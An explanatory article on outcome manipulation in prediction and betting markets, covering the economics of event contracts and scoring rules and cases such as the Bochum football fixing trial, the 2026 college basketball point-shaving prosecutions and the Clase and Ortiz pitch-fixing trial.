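# Outcome manipulation by traders in prediction and betting markets

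## What outcome manipulation is and when it pays

Outcome manipulation means influencing an event, or the measurement used to represent it, so that one's own bet or forecast pays. A boxer does this when he bets against himself and then loses on purpose. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a software developer who buys contracts on a program's delivery date and then shifts the date so that the contracts pay. The problem can arise wherever someone earns money for correctly predicting something they can change, whether they are a gambler or a paid expert.

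Opportunities for outcome manipulation have multiplied recently. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for bets on future events, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

### Event contracts, odds and prices

Traders on these exchanges buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall on New York City on a particular day in March. If a buyer pays $0.75 for the contract and 10 inches fall, the contract pays $1 and the buyer makes $0.25. If no snow falls, the buyer loses the $0.75 and the trader on the "no" side collects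 the $1.

Traders read the price as a probability, so $0.60 means a 60 percent chance. Someone who puts the chance at 70 percent expects to collect 70 cents per contract on average, so they buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 50 percent sells. Chen and Pennock call the resulting price an approximate consensus forecast. It is only approximate because people also trade to reduce their risk. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, describe a car owner who pays $125 for hurricane insurance that is worth $100 on average. In a market full of such buyers, the price would be somewhat above the true chance.

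A bet with a bookmaker pays on the same sort of event as an exchange contract, but the bookmaker sets and adjusts the odds and takes the other side of the bet, while traders on an exchange arrive at the price by dealing with one another. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, drew this contrast in its June rule proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). In August it told the firms it supervises to stop showing prices as American-style bookmaker odds, as Chepkova (2026) reported in *CFTC Tells Prediction Markets*. The distinction matters a good deal in law but very little to a person wondering whether to tamper with the event, since a $1,000 bet at odds of 9 to 1 and 10,000 contracts at $0.10 each both cost $1,000 and return either $10,000 or nothing.

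### Neighboring kinds of misconduct

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) applies the term to markets that firms run among their own staff. Outcome manipulation covers much more than that, and people often confuse it with other things traders do.

Settlement manipulation is outcome manipulation aimed at the price, reading or ruling that decides the payout. For example, a trader who holds a contract on the price of Bitcoin might buy Bitcoin in the last seconds before the contract closes to move that price. Sometimes the manipulation doesn't affect what the contract was meant to track, as when a trader in a weather market heats a thermometer to raise the recorded temperature.

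Price manipulators try to change a market's forecast without changing the event. For example, a rich supporter might buy contracts on a candidate to make the candidate look likely to win. The supporter may well lose money on the trades but hopes to benefit in some other way, typically by influencing people who rely on the market. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes this motive, with managers and policymakers as the targets. Economists disagree about how long price manipulation can distort a forecast. An outcome manipulator, by contrast, makes money from the bet itself and benefits if the price stays wrong until the buying is finished. Robin Hanson's chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* also puts manipulation and sabotage under separate headings.

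Insider trading is trading on non-public knowledge of an event without changing the event. For example, an employee who has seen the launch date might buy contracts on it. The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February 2026 about two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi, according to Dechert.

Insider trading and outcome manipulation are distinct in principle but hard to tell apart in practice, because the same people can often do both. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) give the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also influence it. In their view, the power to interfere is sometimes the source of the knowledge that makes a market useful. The test is whether the event would have gone the same way if the trader had held no contracts,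 which is often hard for an investigator to establish.

### The profit condition

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that pay $1 each, and some action would raise the probability of the event by d. The action adds N × d dollars to the payout the trader can expect. It is profitable on average when

N × d > cost of the action + expected punishment,

where the expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what getting caught costs. Dai and colleagues give the same condition without the punishment term for a trader who pushes an asset's price: the gain on the contracts has to exceed the cost of the push.

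A trader buys 10,000 contracts at $0.10 each, for $1,000 in total, and each contract pays $1 if an event happens. If the chance of the event is 0.10 and nobody interferes, the expected payout is $1,000 and the trader breaks even on average. An action that raises the chance to 0.60 increases the expected payout to $6,000, so it is worth $5,000 to the trader. If the action costs $1,000 to carry out and brings a 5 percent chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $2,500 and the total expected cost is $3,500, so the scheme is profitable. With a 10 percent chance of the penalty, the expected cost would be $6,000, and a trader who cares only about money would not interfere.

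The $5,000 is an upper limit for someone who plans the scheme from the start. Buying 10,000 contracts tends to drive up the price, and if the average purchase costs $0.15, the scheme earns $4,500 before other expenses. Sellers who suspect that somebody is about to raise the chance to 0.60 may also ask for close to $0.60, which leaves little or no profit. For someone who already holds the contracts, the action is worth the full $5,000 regardless of what they paid, because that money is already spent. Someone can therefore place an innocent bet and acquire a motive to interfere later, when they discover that they can influence the event.

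Cheap contracts leave the most room. At $0.50, $1,000 buys 2,000 contracts, and even an action that made the event certain would add only $1,000 to their expected payout. At $0.10 the same money buys 10,000 contracts and certainty adds $9,000. At one cent it would add $99,000, provided that anyone stood ready to sell 100,000 contracts. (The same arithmetic works in reverse for a trader who holds cheap "no" contracts and prevents something everyone expects.)

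Often nobody is willing to take the other side of a large bet, and the market is then too small to make manipulating the event worthwhile. In *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt discuss a market on geopolitical events that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposed in 2003, with the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat among its examples. An assassin could in principle have profited from such a market, but they argue that thin trading would have limited the winnings to about $300, far too little to make the killing pay. This protection weakens as trading grows.

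### Forecasters who are paid by score

A company that wants a probability from a single expert can pay them directly, without having them trade contracts, by using a scoring rule. This is a formula that sets the payment based on the stated probability and the eventual result. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

The quadratic rule is the easiest to work with. Count the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the forecaster the square of the difference between the report and the result. A report of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it fails to. For a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports r, the expected loss comes to

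(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r equals p. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and the rule is proper. (Wang and Yu use a version of the rule with twice the loss, which changes nothing of substance.)

The second term, p(1 − p), is the expected loss an honest forecaster still faces because the event is uncertain. The forecaster can reduce it only by changing the event's probability, not by changing the report. At a probability of 0.5, an honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. Moving the probability to either 0.9 or 0.1 before reporting lowers that loss to 0.09. Before reporting, the forecaster therefore has no preferred outcome and gains from making the event more predictable in either direction.

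This motive is odd, and in one respect worse than a bettor's. Someone who bets that a project will be delivered on time at least wants it to be on time. A forecaster who hasn't reported yet will aim for whichever outcome is easier to cause, and that is usually a late delivery.

This also happens under the logarithmic rule, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same move from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected loss from about 0.69 to about 0.33. Wang and Yu give the general theorem that, under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's average score plotted against p is a strictly convex curve, shaped like a bowl. If the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, the curve is lowest at one half and the score improves toward both ends. A proper rule can also treat the two outcomes differently, as principal-aligned rules do so that they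 never reward a forecaster for making the outcome worse for whoever is paying.

Once a forecaster has reported a probability of 0.7, they lose 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so they now want it to happen, as a bettor on the event would. The gap between the two losses, which is 2r − 1 for a report of r, determines the size of the equivalent bet. If one unit of loss costs the forecaster $10,000, a report of 0.7 creates the same incentive as holding 4,000 event contracts, and raising the chance of the event from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth $800. A report of 0.3 is equivalent to holding 4,000 contracts on the other side. Only a report of exactly 0.5 leaves the forecaster with no stake in the outcome.

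Chakraborty and Das proved a version of this for two traders, Alice and Bob, in a market scoring rule, where each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. The price starts at one half. Alice moves it, Bob may move it again, and then each casts a vote of 0 or 1. The result is the average of the two votes. Alice's best vote is 1 if she raised the price and 0 if she lowered it, whatever Bob does and whatever private information she has about the question.

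Alice is sure to vote 1, so Bob can make the result either 1 or one half. The quadratic rule pays more for a larger correction, so he picks whichever result is farther from the price she left. If she left it below 0.75, he moves the price to 1 and votes with her. If she left it above 0.75, he moves the price to one half and votes against her. The model is deliberately a worst case, with two people in full control of the result, but it shows that a sequence of forecasts can look honest and end in a perfectly accurate price even though Bob's vote does not depend on what he believes.

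### What decides whether it pays

Whether the event is a boxing match or a software release, the motive to manipulate it depends on four things: the size of the trader's stake, the trader's power over the event, what the trader must give up to act, and the chance and penalty of getting caught. The first two multiply, so having either one close to zero can remove the motive. A single voter in a national election could hold a fortune in contracts but would have almost no power over the result, which is why Chakraborty and Das leave large elections out of their analysis. An athlete may control the next play completely but find nobody willing to take more than a small bet on it.

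American regulators have focused on people's power over the event. US law already requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the CFTC's June proposal went further by favoring contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, over contracts that depend on one person's actions, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the agency approved a final rule that sets up a 90-day review for contracts involving gaming, war, assassination and certain other activities, and the CFTC can block those it finds contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

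How hard it is to manipulate an outcome depends mostly on the event. Moving the price of Bitcoin is expensive because so many other people trade it, but a developer may be able to miss a deadline just by working slowly for a few afternoons. The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate, and the new exchanges have both raised and lowered it. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, so anyone can add up an account's profits. But the accounts are pseudonymous, and a trader has to be identified before they can be penalized.

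## Match-fixing by gamblers and betting syndicates

A boxer who bets against himself both places the bet and loses the fight. In most match-fixing, different people do these two things. A gambler who can place a large bet but has no way to influence the match bribes a player or referee, who can influence it but may not have much money to bet.

### The Bochum case

In 2011 a court in Bochum, Germany, convicted two gamblers, Ante Sapina and Marijo Cvrtak, of fraud for betting on football matches they had rigged. DW's *Match-fixing kingpin Ante Sapina goes on re-trial in Germany* (2013) reports that they bribed players and referees in 2008 and 2009. They placed their bets at fixed odds with bookmakers in Europe and Asia. Most of these details come from the appeal judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2012).

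Sapina bet on 22 rigged matches and Cvrtak on 26. Most were the same matches, so the judgment covers 28 in all, and the bets won in 23 of them. Sapina's profit on a winning match ranged from €7,500 to about €535,000, and Cvrtak's from about €10,000 to €561,000. RNZ gave a total of about 50 matches, which may count the shared ones twice, and put Sapina's reported profit at $5 million.

The matches included a Champions League game between Debrecen and Fiorentina and a World Cup qualifier between Liechtenstein and Finland, according to Gaming Intelligence. Soccer America reported that referees took the bribes in most cases. According to the appeal judgment, which gives no figures for the bribes, Sapina usually bet through a London brokerage firm whose staff knew that he was rigging the matches. In August 2008 he agreed with three people at the firm to rate each match in stars, with more stars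 the more players he had bribed. The firm gave him slightly worse odds than the Asian bookmakers offered and kept the difference. When a match looked safe, its staff also bet on it for themselves without telling him. Cvrtak also placed extra bets without telling Sapina, on matches the two had already bet on together.

The judges treated this as fraud against the bookmakers. In their view, anyone who places a bet tacitly assures the other party to the bet that they haven't rigged the event. Prosecutors therefore didn't need to prove that a bribe had changed a result, which can be very hard to do. Arab News' *Three jailed in football match fixing trial* reports that in an earlier trial of other members of the ring, the court could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that anyone had altered the matches.

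The BGH's method for calculating the bookmakers' loss closely resembles the profit condition for outcome manipulation. A bribe that raises the chance of winning makes the bet more valuable at the bookmaker's expense, even if the bet loses. To estimate the change, the judges suggested starting from the opening odds and considering how many players the gamblers had bribed and how important those players were.

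Sapina and Cvrtak were each sentenced to five and a half years in prison in 2011. The BGH sent parts of the case back to the Bochum court, partly because it had not properly considered reducing Sapina's sentence for helping investigators in more than 30 interviews. The Bochum court then cut both sentences to five years, as the Associated Press (2014) reported.

This was Sapina's second conviction. According to DW, he had earlier received a sentence of two years and eleven months for his part in a ring that fixed 23 games with the help of the referee Robert Hoyzer. He told the Bochum court that he went back to betting large sums on rigged matches soon after the 2006 World Cup.

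### Point-shaving in American college basketball

Many basketball bets depend on the margin of victory. If bookmakers favor Georgetown over DePaul by 2.5 points, a bet on Georgetown pays only if Georgetown wins by three or more. A bet on DePaul pays if DePaul wins outright or loses by one or two. In either case, DePaul has "covered the spread". Point-shaving means playing badly on purpose so that one's own team fails to cover the spread.

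In January 2026 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over an alleged point-shaving scheme. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, gamblers first bribed players in the Chinese professional league. One leading scorer's share was nearly $200,000 in cash, left in a storage unit in Florida. The gamblers then allegedly turned to American college games, usually offering players $10,000 to $30,000 a game. Over two seasons, more than 39 players on more than 17 teams allegedly fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games.

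The gamblers' bets on a game usually reached six figures, according to Front Office Sports, and they won often but not always. In March 2024, when one bribed player's team was tied at halftime, the recruiter Jalen Smith texted the player that the game needed to "be a blowout", according to *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

Jalen Smith received a six-year sentence in October 2026, the first in the case (Tupikova, 2026, *NCAA Point-Shaving Fixer Jalen Smith Sentenced to Six Years*). He had also pleaded guilty to a firearms charge. Shane Hennen, who placed and arranged large bets on the fixed games, pleaded guilty the same week (Field Level Media, 2026, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*).

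The players have fared much better so far. The first two to be sentenced, in November, each got less than a year (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Two ex-college hoops players receive jail time for role in point shaving*). One of them, Dyquavion Short, who had played for the University of New Orleans, got one day in prison followed by two years of supervision (Tupikova, 2026, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*). Other defendants may get longer terms, and several major betting cases are due in court in 2027.

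### What a bribe has to cover

For a player who cares only about money, taking a bribe pays if

bribe > chance of getting caught × (future earnings lost + cost of the punishment).

Suppose a player has one season left, earns $40,000 a year more from basketball than they could elsewhere, and would pay $30,000 to avoid the likely punishment. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the expected cost is $7,000, and a $10,000 bribe more than covers it. A player with ten seasons left at $2 million a year has $20 million to lose. With the same 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $2 million, which is more than most fixers could hope to win on a game.

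The formula leaves out conscience and loyalty to teammates, which presumably stop many players who would expect to gain from taking a bribe. The college case still fits it quite well. Prosecutors allege that the fixers looked for players for whom a bribe would meaningfully supplement or exceed what they could legally earn from endorsements. More than 39 players received hundreds of thousands of dollars between them. Since the total was less than $1 million, the average was under about $26,000 each.

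The maximum prison terms were five years for bribery and 20 for wire fraud, but a player who looks at Short's sentence may expect far less. If they also have no professional career ahead, they have little to lose beyond their place on the team and a clean record. Nobody can measure the chance of getting caught, because undetected fixes can't be counted.

The fixer has to pay the bribe out of the winnings, and some fixes will fail. Sapina's bets won in 19 of his 22 matches. If he had bet at even odds each time, every €100,000 he staked would have earned about €73,000 on average, before bribes. At the same odds and success rate, a €20,000 bet on each match would have earned about €14,500 on average, which might not be enough to bribe more than one player.

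The profit from a fix is therefore limited by how much the fixer can bet and at what odds. Bookmakers cap the size of bets and shorten the odds on an outcome as money comes in on it, so each further bet pays less. The London brokers' private bets would have used up some of the amount that bookmakers were willing to accept on Sapina's matches. Everyone who knows about a fix has a reason to bet on it, and those bets reduce the profit of the person who paid for it.

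In one of the alleged college fixes, the gamblers bet about $27,000 on the first half of DePaul's February 2024 game against Georgetown after reaching an agreement with four DePaul players, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Inside six college basketball games the feds say were fixed*. Georgetown led 41 to 28 at halftime. At roughly even odds, the bet would have won about $27,000, less than the $40,000 needed to pay four players the usual $10,000 bribe. The players may have shared a payment or accepted less, or the gamblers may have had other money on the game.

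### Counts of suspicious matches

Sportradar, a company that monitors betting for sports bodies and bookmakers, identified 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, down slightly from 1,128 in 2024 (Sportradar, *Integrity in Action 2025*, 2026).

| Sport | Suspicious matches, 2025 | Share of monitored matches |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 618 | 1 in 326 |
| Basketball | 233 | 1 in 344 |
| Tennis | 78 | 1 in 653 |
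| Table tennis | 65 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Cricket | 59 | not given |
| All monitored sports | 1,116 | 1 in 709 |

A match counts as suspicious when Sportradar's software flags the betting on it and a human analyst then agrees that it looks wrong. This is evidence of a fix, but well short of proof. Statistical tests for fixing also raise false alarms. Sportradar describes its figures as indicative because it doesn't monitor every sport or competition in the same way. The number of matches used to calculate the rates is also unclear. A rate of 1 in 709 implies about 790,000 matches, but Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026) says the company monitored more than a million events.

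The counts also depend on monitoring and on bookmakers' rules. Sportradar attributes a rise in suspicious cricket matches from 16 to 59 in a year partly to new short-format competitions and partly to improvements in its own software. Malta's gambling regulator found that a firm may report few suspicious bets because it sets tight betting limits, according to *MGA Review* (2026). The low count could mean that fixers had little to gain there or that they bet elsewhere.

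The college basketball case suggests how much the counts can miss. Sportradar identified three suspicious basketball matches in all of North and Central America in 2024 and ten in 2025. Prosecutors allege that gamblers fixed or tried to fix more than 29 college games over two seasons, the second of which ended in 2025. A few of these games may have been played in late 2023, and some of the attempts failed. Even so, Sportradar's 13 matches are unlikely to include most of the games in the indictment.

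In October 2025 the Turkish football federation's president said that 371 of the country's 571 active referees had betting accounts and 152 had bet on football, according to The Levant Files' *Turkey's Refereeing Chief Detained as Football Faces Fresh Scrutiny* (2026). A referee who bets on football has a conflict of interest, but the figures don't show how many bet on matches they controlled or whether any of them fixed a match. In September 2026 police detained the head of the refereeing board and six others in a separate investigation. Brown's *Turkish refereeing arrests deepen football governance scrutiny* (2026) notes that the allegations concern how officials graded and assigned referees, and that the justice minister announced no finding about any particular match.

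### Where fixing clusters

The bribe formula suggests that fixing should be most common where pay is low. The college case supports this. Most of the 17 teams listed in Sports Illustrated's *20 college basketball players indicted in federal point shaving case* are smaller programs such as Coppin State and Nicholls State, although DePaul plays in a major conference. In table tennis, only two of the 65 matches that Sportradar found suspicious were at events of the international federation or its professional tour. About two-thirds of the suspicious cricket matches were in smaller competitions.

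In soccer, by contrast, the top two divisions of national leagues produced 57 percent of suspicious matches, which Sportradar attributes to the heavier betting on these leagues. But Sportradar sorts matches by division rather than by wages, and the best league in a small country may pay its players less than the third division of a rich one. Its figures are also shares of the suspicious matches, so they don't show whether a top-division match is more likely to be suspicious than one lower down. The sums above suggest that fixers do best where betting is heavy compared with what the players earn. An amateur match would be cheap to fix, but there may be nobody willing to take a large bet on it.

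Fixing should also be cheaper when the result matters little to one side, because a player gives up less by losing. The usual example is a team that has already avoided relegation. Sportradar doesn't sort matches this way, so its counts can't test the idea. The closest evidence in the college case is that the fixers generally chose underdogs. A team that expects to lose by three gives up nothing in the standings by losing by thirteen, but the difference matters a great deal to gamblers. This advantage disappears if the underdog starts to play well, as Smith found at halftime.

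Sportradar marked tennis matches as suspicious only half as often as soccer matches, and table tennis matches less than a tenth as often, even though a singles tennis player can lose without anyone else's help. The data therefore give less support to the argument that fixing should be common in sports where one person decides the result. Differences in which competitions Sportradar covers may explain some of the gap, but control by one person clearly isn't enough on its own to make a sport a common target for fixers.

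Individuals also have more control over team sports than it seems. A referee can decide a soccer match with a single penalty, which helps explain why Sapina's ring focused so much on referees. A gambler who bets on one incident needs to bribe only the person who controls it. In cricket, 91 percent of the suspicious cases in 2025 involved incidents such as the number of runs in an over (a set of six balls), and Sportradar often suspected only one or two participants.

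## Fixing single plays: the Clase and Ortiz pitching case

Most of the cricket cases that Sportradar flagged involve spot-fixing, which means arranging one play or incident within a contest without fixing its result. The most detailed evidence of how spot-fixing works comes from American baseball. On December 7, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a relief pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers who bet on his pitches. The jury acquitted his teammate Luis Ortiz of three conspiracy charges but convicted him of conspiracy to launder money, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026).

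### Bets on a single pitch

A pitch that misses the strike zone counts as a "ball" if the batter doesn't swing at it. Four balls let the batter walk to first base, so a single ball does little harm. American sportsbooks take proposition bets, which are bets on a detail of a game rather than on who wins. Some are micro-bets on a single pitch, settled within seconds. For example, a gambler can bet that a pitch will be a ball or that it will be slower than a stated speed.

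The original indictment, *United States of America against Emmanuel Clase de la Cruz* (U.S. Department of Justice, November 2025), alleges that Clase began agreeing on pitches with a gambler in May 2023. He usually promised a ball, and usually a slider, which is slower than his main pitch. According to *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025), he threw many of these pitches into the dirt so that umpires would call them balls. The gamblers placed more than a hundred bets on his pitches with two legal sportsbooks. Ortiz allegedly joined the scheme in June 2025.

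The indictment describes eleven pitches:

| Date | Pitcher | What the gamblers bet on | Result for the gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2023 | Clase | faster than 94.95 mph | won about $27,000 |
| June 3, 2023 | Clase | ball, slower than 94.95 mph | won about $38,000 |
| June 7, 2023 | Clase | ball, slower than 94.95 mph | won about $58,000 |
| April 12, 2025 | Clase | ball, slower than 98.45 mph | won about $15,000 |
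| April 26, 2025 | Clase | slower than 97.95 mph | won about $11,000 |
| May 11, 2025 | Clase | ball | won about $11,000 |
| May 13, 2025 | Clase | ball, slower than 99.45 mph | won about $3,500 |
| May 17, 2025 | Clase | ball, slower than 97.95 mph | won about $10,000 |
| May 28, 2025 | Clase | ball | lost about $4,000 |
| June 15, 2025 | Ortiz | ball | collected about $26,000 on $13,000 |
| June 27, 2025 | Ortiz | ball | collected about $37,000 on $18,000 |

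The pitch of May 19, 2023 may not have been manipulated. Clase threw most of his pitches hard, so a gambler who bet on a fast one may have needed only a tip about what he was going to throw anyway. Betting on such a tip would be insider trading, whereas throwing a slow pitch into the dirt by arrangement is outcome manipulation. Robinson Vasquez Germosen, an alleged go-between, had asked for tips about fast pitches two weeks before the May 19 pitch. In *United States of America against Robinson Vasquez Germosen*, the FBI agent Giarrusso (2025) quotes his voice message: "when you throw 100 and over, let me know".

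The fraud charge covered both. The sportsbooks' terms of use barred customers from using non-public information to bet, including anything an athlete had told them. The gamblers had accepted these written terms, whereas the judges in the Bochum case had relied on a tacit promise.

### The wider allegations and the trial

The first indictment covered nine games in which Clase pitched. According to James (2026), in *Clase Alleged Pitch-Fixing Might Have Been Broader Than Federal Indictments Revealed*, ESPN quoted a court filing in February 2026 that put the number at 48, and another filing said that at least 250 pitches were in question. Ortiz's lawyers gave the figure of 48 in a request for a separate trial, stressing that Clase was much more deeply involved than Ortiz. By the next day, that passage was blacked out in the public version of the filing.

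The revised indictment, unsealed a week later, was much narrower. It added at least five games, according to Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used 'Rooster' Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026), and also charged Vasquez. Field Level Media reported that it accused Clase of fixing 15 pitches, including one in the ninth inning of a 2024 playoff game, and of planning three more for games in which he never pitched. The trial opened on November 2 and focused on 18 pitches by Clase and two by Ortiz, so the jury's verdict doesn't settle whether Clase fixed pitches in anything like 48 games. Prosecutors said the gamblers had won at least $460,000 in all.

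Both pitchers had pleaded not guilty. Several gamblers testified that they had bet on inside information. The defense argued that the case depended on a cooperator who had admitted deceiving others in the alleged conspiracy, according to Law360's *Feds' Prop Bet Case Based On Lies, MLB Pitchers Tell Jury*. The lawyers also argued that messages about "roosters", which prosecutors read as code for pitches, were about cockfighting. Giarrusso had conceded that Clase bet on cockfights and that some of his messages were about birds. But one exchange, from May 18, 2025, is hard to read as being about a cockfight. Vasquez told Clase to "throw a rock at the first rooster in today's fight", and Clase replied that it was easy and added "yes, low".

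Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed his client communicating with a bettor. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the evidence on money laundering included an exchange between the two pitchers. According to the indictment, Clase told Ortiz in a message to have an associate describe a transfer as payment for a horse, and Ortiz answered, "Okay, perfect."

### Why a single pitch is easier to fix

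A soccer fixer may have to bribe several players and still lose the bet, whereas a pitcher can throw a ball without any help, so gamblers need to pay only him. The batter can still spoil the fix, as happened on May 28, 2025, when Clase threw what looked like a ball and the batter swung at it, making it a strike. One gambler had included eight of Clase's pitches in larger combined bets, and this was the only one of the eight he got wrong.

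Clase also couldn't decide when he would play. Relief pitchers enter late in a game, if at all, and Clase didn't pitch on May 18. Ortiz, as a starting pitcher, knew in advance that he would play, so he could allegedly promise before the game to rig the first pitch of the second inning. Clase had to coordinate during games, using his phone in breach of baseball's rules. On April 26, 2025, he texted a gambler at 3:16 p.m. and then spoke to him for about two minutes. The gamblers won about $11,000 four minutes after the call.

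This speed helps fixers because the bookmaker has little time to notice the bets and change the odds, and others have less time to hear about the fix and bet on it too, as Sapina's London brokers did. The gamblers also get their money back quickly and can try again in the next game.

Throwing one ball on purpose rarely changes who wins, and the Guardians won the May 28 game. Every pitcher sometimes misses the strike zone by accident, so teammates and spectators have no particular reason to suspect a bad pitch. By contrast, a basketball player who shaves points has to play badly for much of a game, in front of a coach who may take him out.

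The disadvantage is that the winnings are small. The largest win in the indictment was about $58,000, roughly a tenth of what Sapina made on his best match. The gamblers tried to win more with parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. A $1,000 parlay of two even-odds bets returns $4,000 if both win, which should happen one time in four, so the expected return is $1,000. If a pitcher has guaranteed one of the bets, the parlay wins half the time and the expected return is $2,000.

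### Who profited

The prosecution's figures in the indictment are enough to apply the profit condition to Ortiz's two pitches, although the jury acquitted him of the fraud and bribery charges.

On June 15 the gamblers bet $13,000 and collected $26,000, which is like buying 26,000 event contracts at $0.50 each. If the chance of a ball was one half, making it certain added $13,000 to their expected payout. The bribes came to $10,000, half for Ortiz and half for Clase for organizing the fix, which left the gamblers $3,000. On June 27 they made $19,000 on their bets and owed $14,000 in bribes, so they kept $5,000.

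Even these small profits depended on the pitch counting as a ball. If a fix worked seven times in eight, as in the parlays on Clase's pitches, the expected payout on June 15 would have been $22,750, slightly less than the $23,000 that the bets and bribes cost. On June 27, the gamblers would have made an average profit of $375. They would have done somewhat better if they owed bribes only for winning pitches. Eight pitches are also too few to give a reliable success rate. Still, the bribes seem to have taken up most of the gain, leaving very little to compensate the gamblers for any risk of prison.

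The calculation looks different for the group as a whole, because a bribe only moves money between its members. Together they gained $13,000 and $19,000, and risked punishment and two careers. For the June 27 pitch, Clase allegedly supplied $15,000 in cash for the betting and charged $7,000 for arranging the pitch. The earlier pitches may have been much more profitable for the gamblers because, according to the indictment, Clase began asking for bribes around April 2025, almost two years after the $58,000 win.

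It is much harder to see why Clase thought the risk was worth taking. His five-year, $20 million contract paid an average of $4 million a season. For someone who cares only about money, risking a season's pay for $7,000 makes sense only if the chance of losing that pay is below about 1 in 570. But Sports Illustrated's *Emmanuel Clase Threw Away Potential Hall of Fame Career* (2026) puts his lost earnings in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If he stood to lose $100 million, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 14,000, even before counting the possible prison sentence.

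Unlike the college basketball players, Clase doesn't fit the idea that fixers succeed where pay is low. He may have thought nobody could prove a bad pitch was deliberate. Friendship may also have mattered more than money at first, since prosecutors said the scheme began when an old friend from the Dominican Republic, a gambler, moved in with him.

Some evidence suggests that the risk of getting caught affected the scheme. In 2024 investigators found that Ippei Mizuhara, the interpreter for the baseball star Shohei Ohtani, had stolen from him to pay gambling debts. Purdum (2026), in *Witness*, reports that one gambler testified that his tips on Clase's pitches stopped because of the increased scrutiny that followed. If so, the effect didn't last. Giarrusso describes winning bets on Clase's pitches that September and October.

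### The Lord's Test and Jontay Porter

In August 2010 an undercover reporter for the British newspaper *News of the World* paid a cricket agent, Mazhar Majeed, £150,000. Majeed said in advance when two Pakistani bowlers, Mohammad Amir and Mohammad Asif, would bowl no-balls in a match against England at Lord's in London. A no-ball is an illegal delivery, in this case because the bowler stepped too far forward. It gives the other side one run, and the bowler has to bowl again. All three no-balls came when Majeed had said they would.

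The bowlers had even more control than Clase, because a batter can't turn a no-ball into a legal delivery by swinging at it. The Pakistan captain, Salman Butt, was also involved, and he decided who bowled when. Pakistan lost by an innings and 225 runs, so the extra runs made no difference. The newspaper had asked for the no-balls as proof that Majeed controlled the players, and placed no bets on them. An English court jailed all four men in 2011. Betting records played no part in exposing them, and without the reporter the no-balls would probably have passed as ordinary mistakes.

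Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors basketball team, controlled his statistics in a different way, by leaving games early. He left two games after a few minutes, in January and March 2024, citing an eye injury in one and illness in the other. Gamblers who knew his plans had bet that he would finish below the bookmakers' figures for points, rebounds and other statistics. A player can ensure that he scores less than expected by leaving the court, but he has no sure way to score more. Porter pleaded guilty later that year.

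Porter was caught because one bet was extraordinarily large for a wager on a little-known reserve. Before the March game, a gambler staked $80,000 on a parlay that would have paid $1.1 million, the equivalent of buying event contracts at about seven cents. The sportsbook froze the bet, and bookmakers and a monitoring firm alerted the league, which banned Porter for life in April 2024. Prosecutors have since accused Terry Rozier, a much better-paid player, of taking a bribe to leave a March 2023 game early (Boone, 2026, *Former Miami Heat guard Terry Rozier indicted on new bribery charges*).

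### Whether legal betting causes the problem or exposes it

Legal sports betting has spread to 39 states since the US Supreme Court cleared the way for it in 2018. Critics blame legal proposition bets for the scandals that followed. Clase's case is good evidence for their view, because the gamblers bet with legal sportsbooks that offered odds on a single pitch. News 12 describes the gamblers who testified as small-time. They might have struggled to find an illegal bookmaker who would take several thousand dollars on the speed of a pitch at a few minutes' notice.

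Defenders of legal betting reply that fixing is much older than legal sportsbooks, which at least keep records and watch for odd bets. Porter's case supports them, as does the way the baseball case came to light. In June 2025 IC360, a firm that monitors betting, alerted sportsbooks to unusual bets on Ortiz's two pitches, and both pitchers were on leave by the end of July. Investigators could then match named accounts and the timing of bets with phone messages and bank transfers. Exposing the fixing at Lord's had depended on a newspaper willing to spend £150,000.

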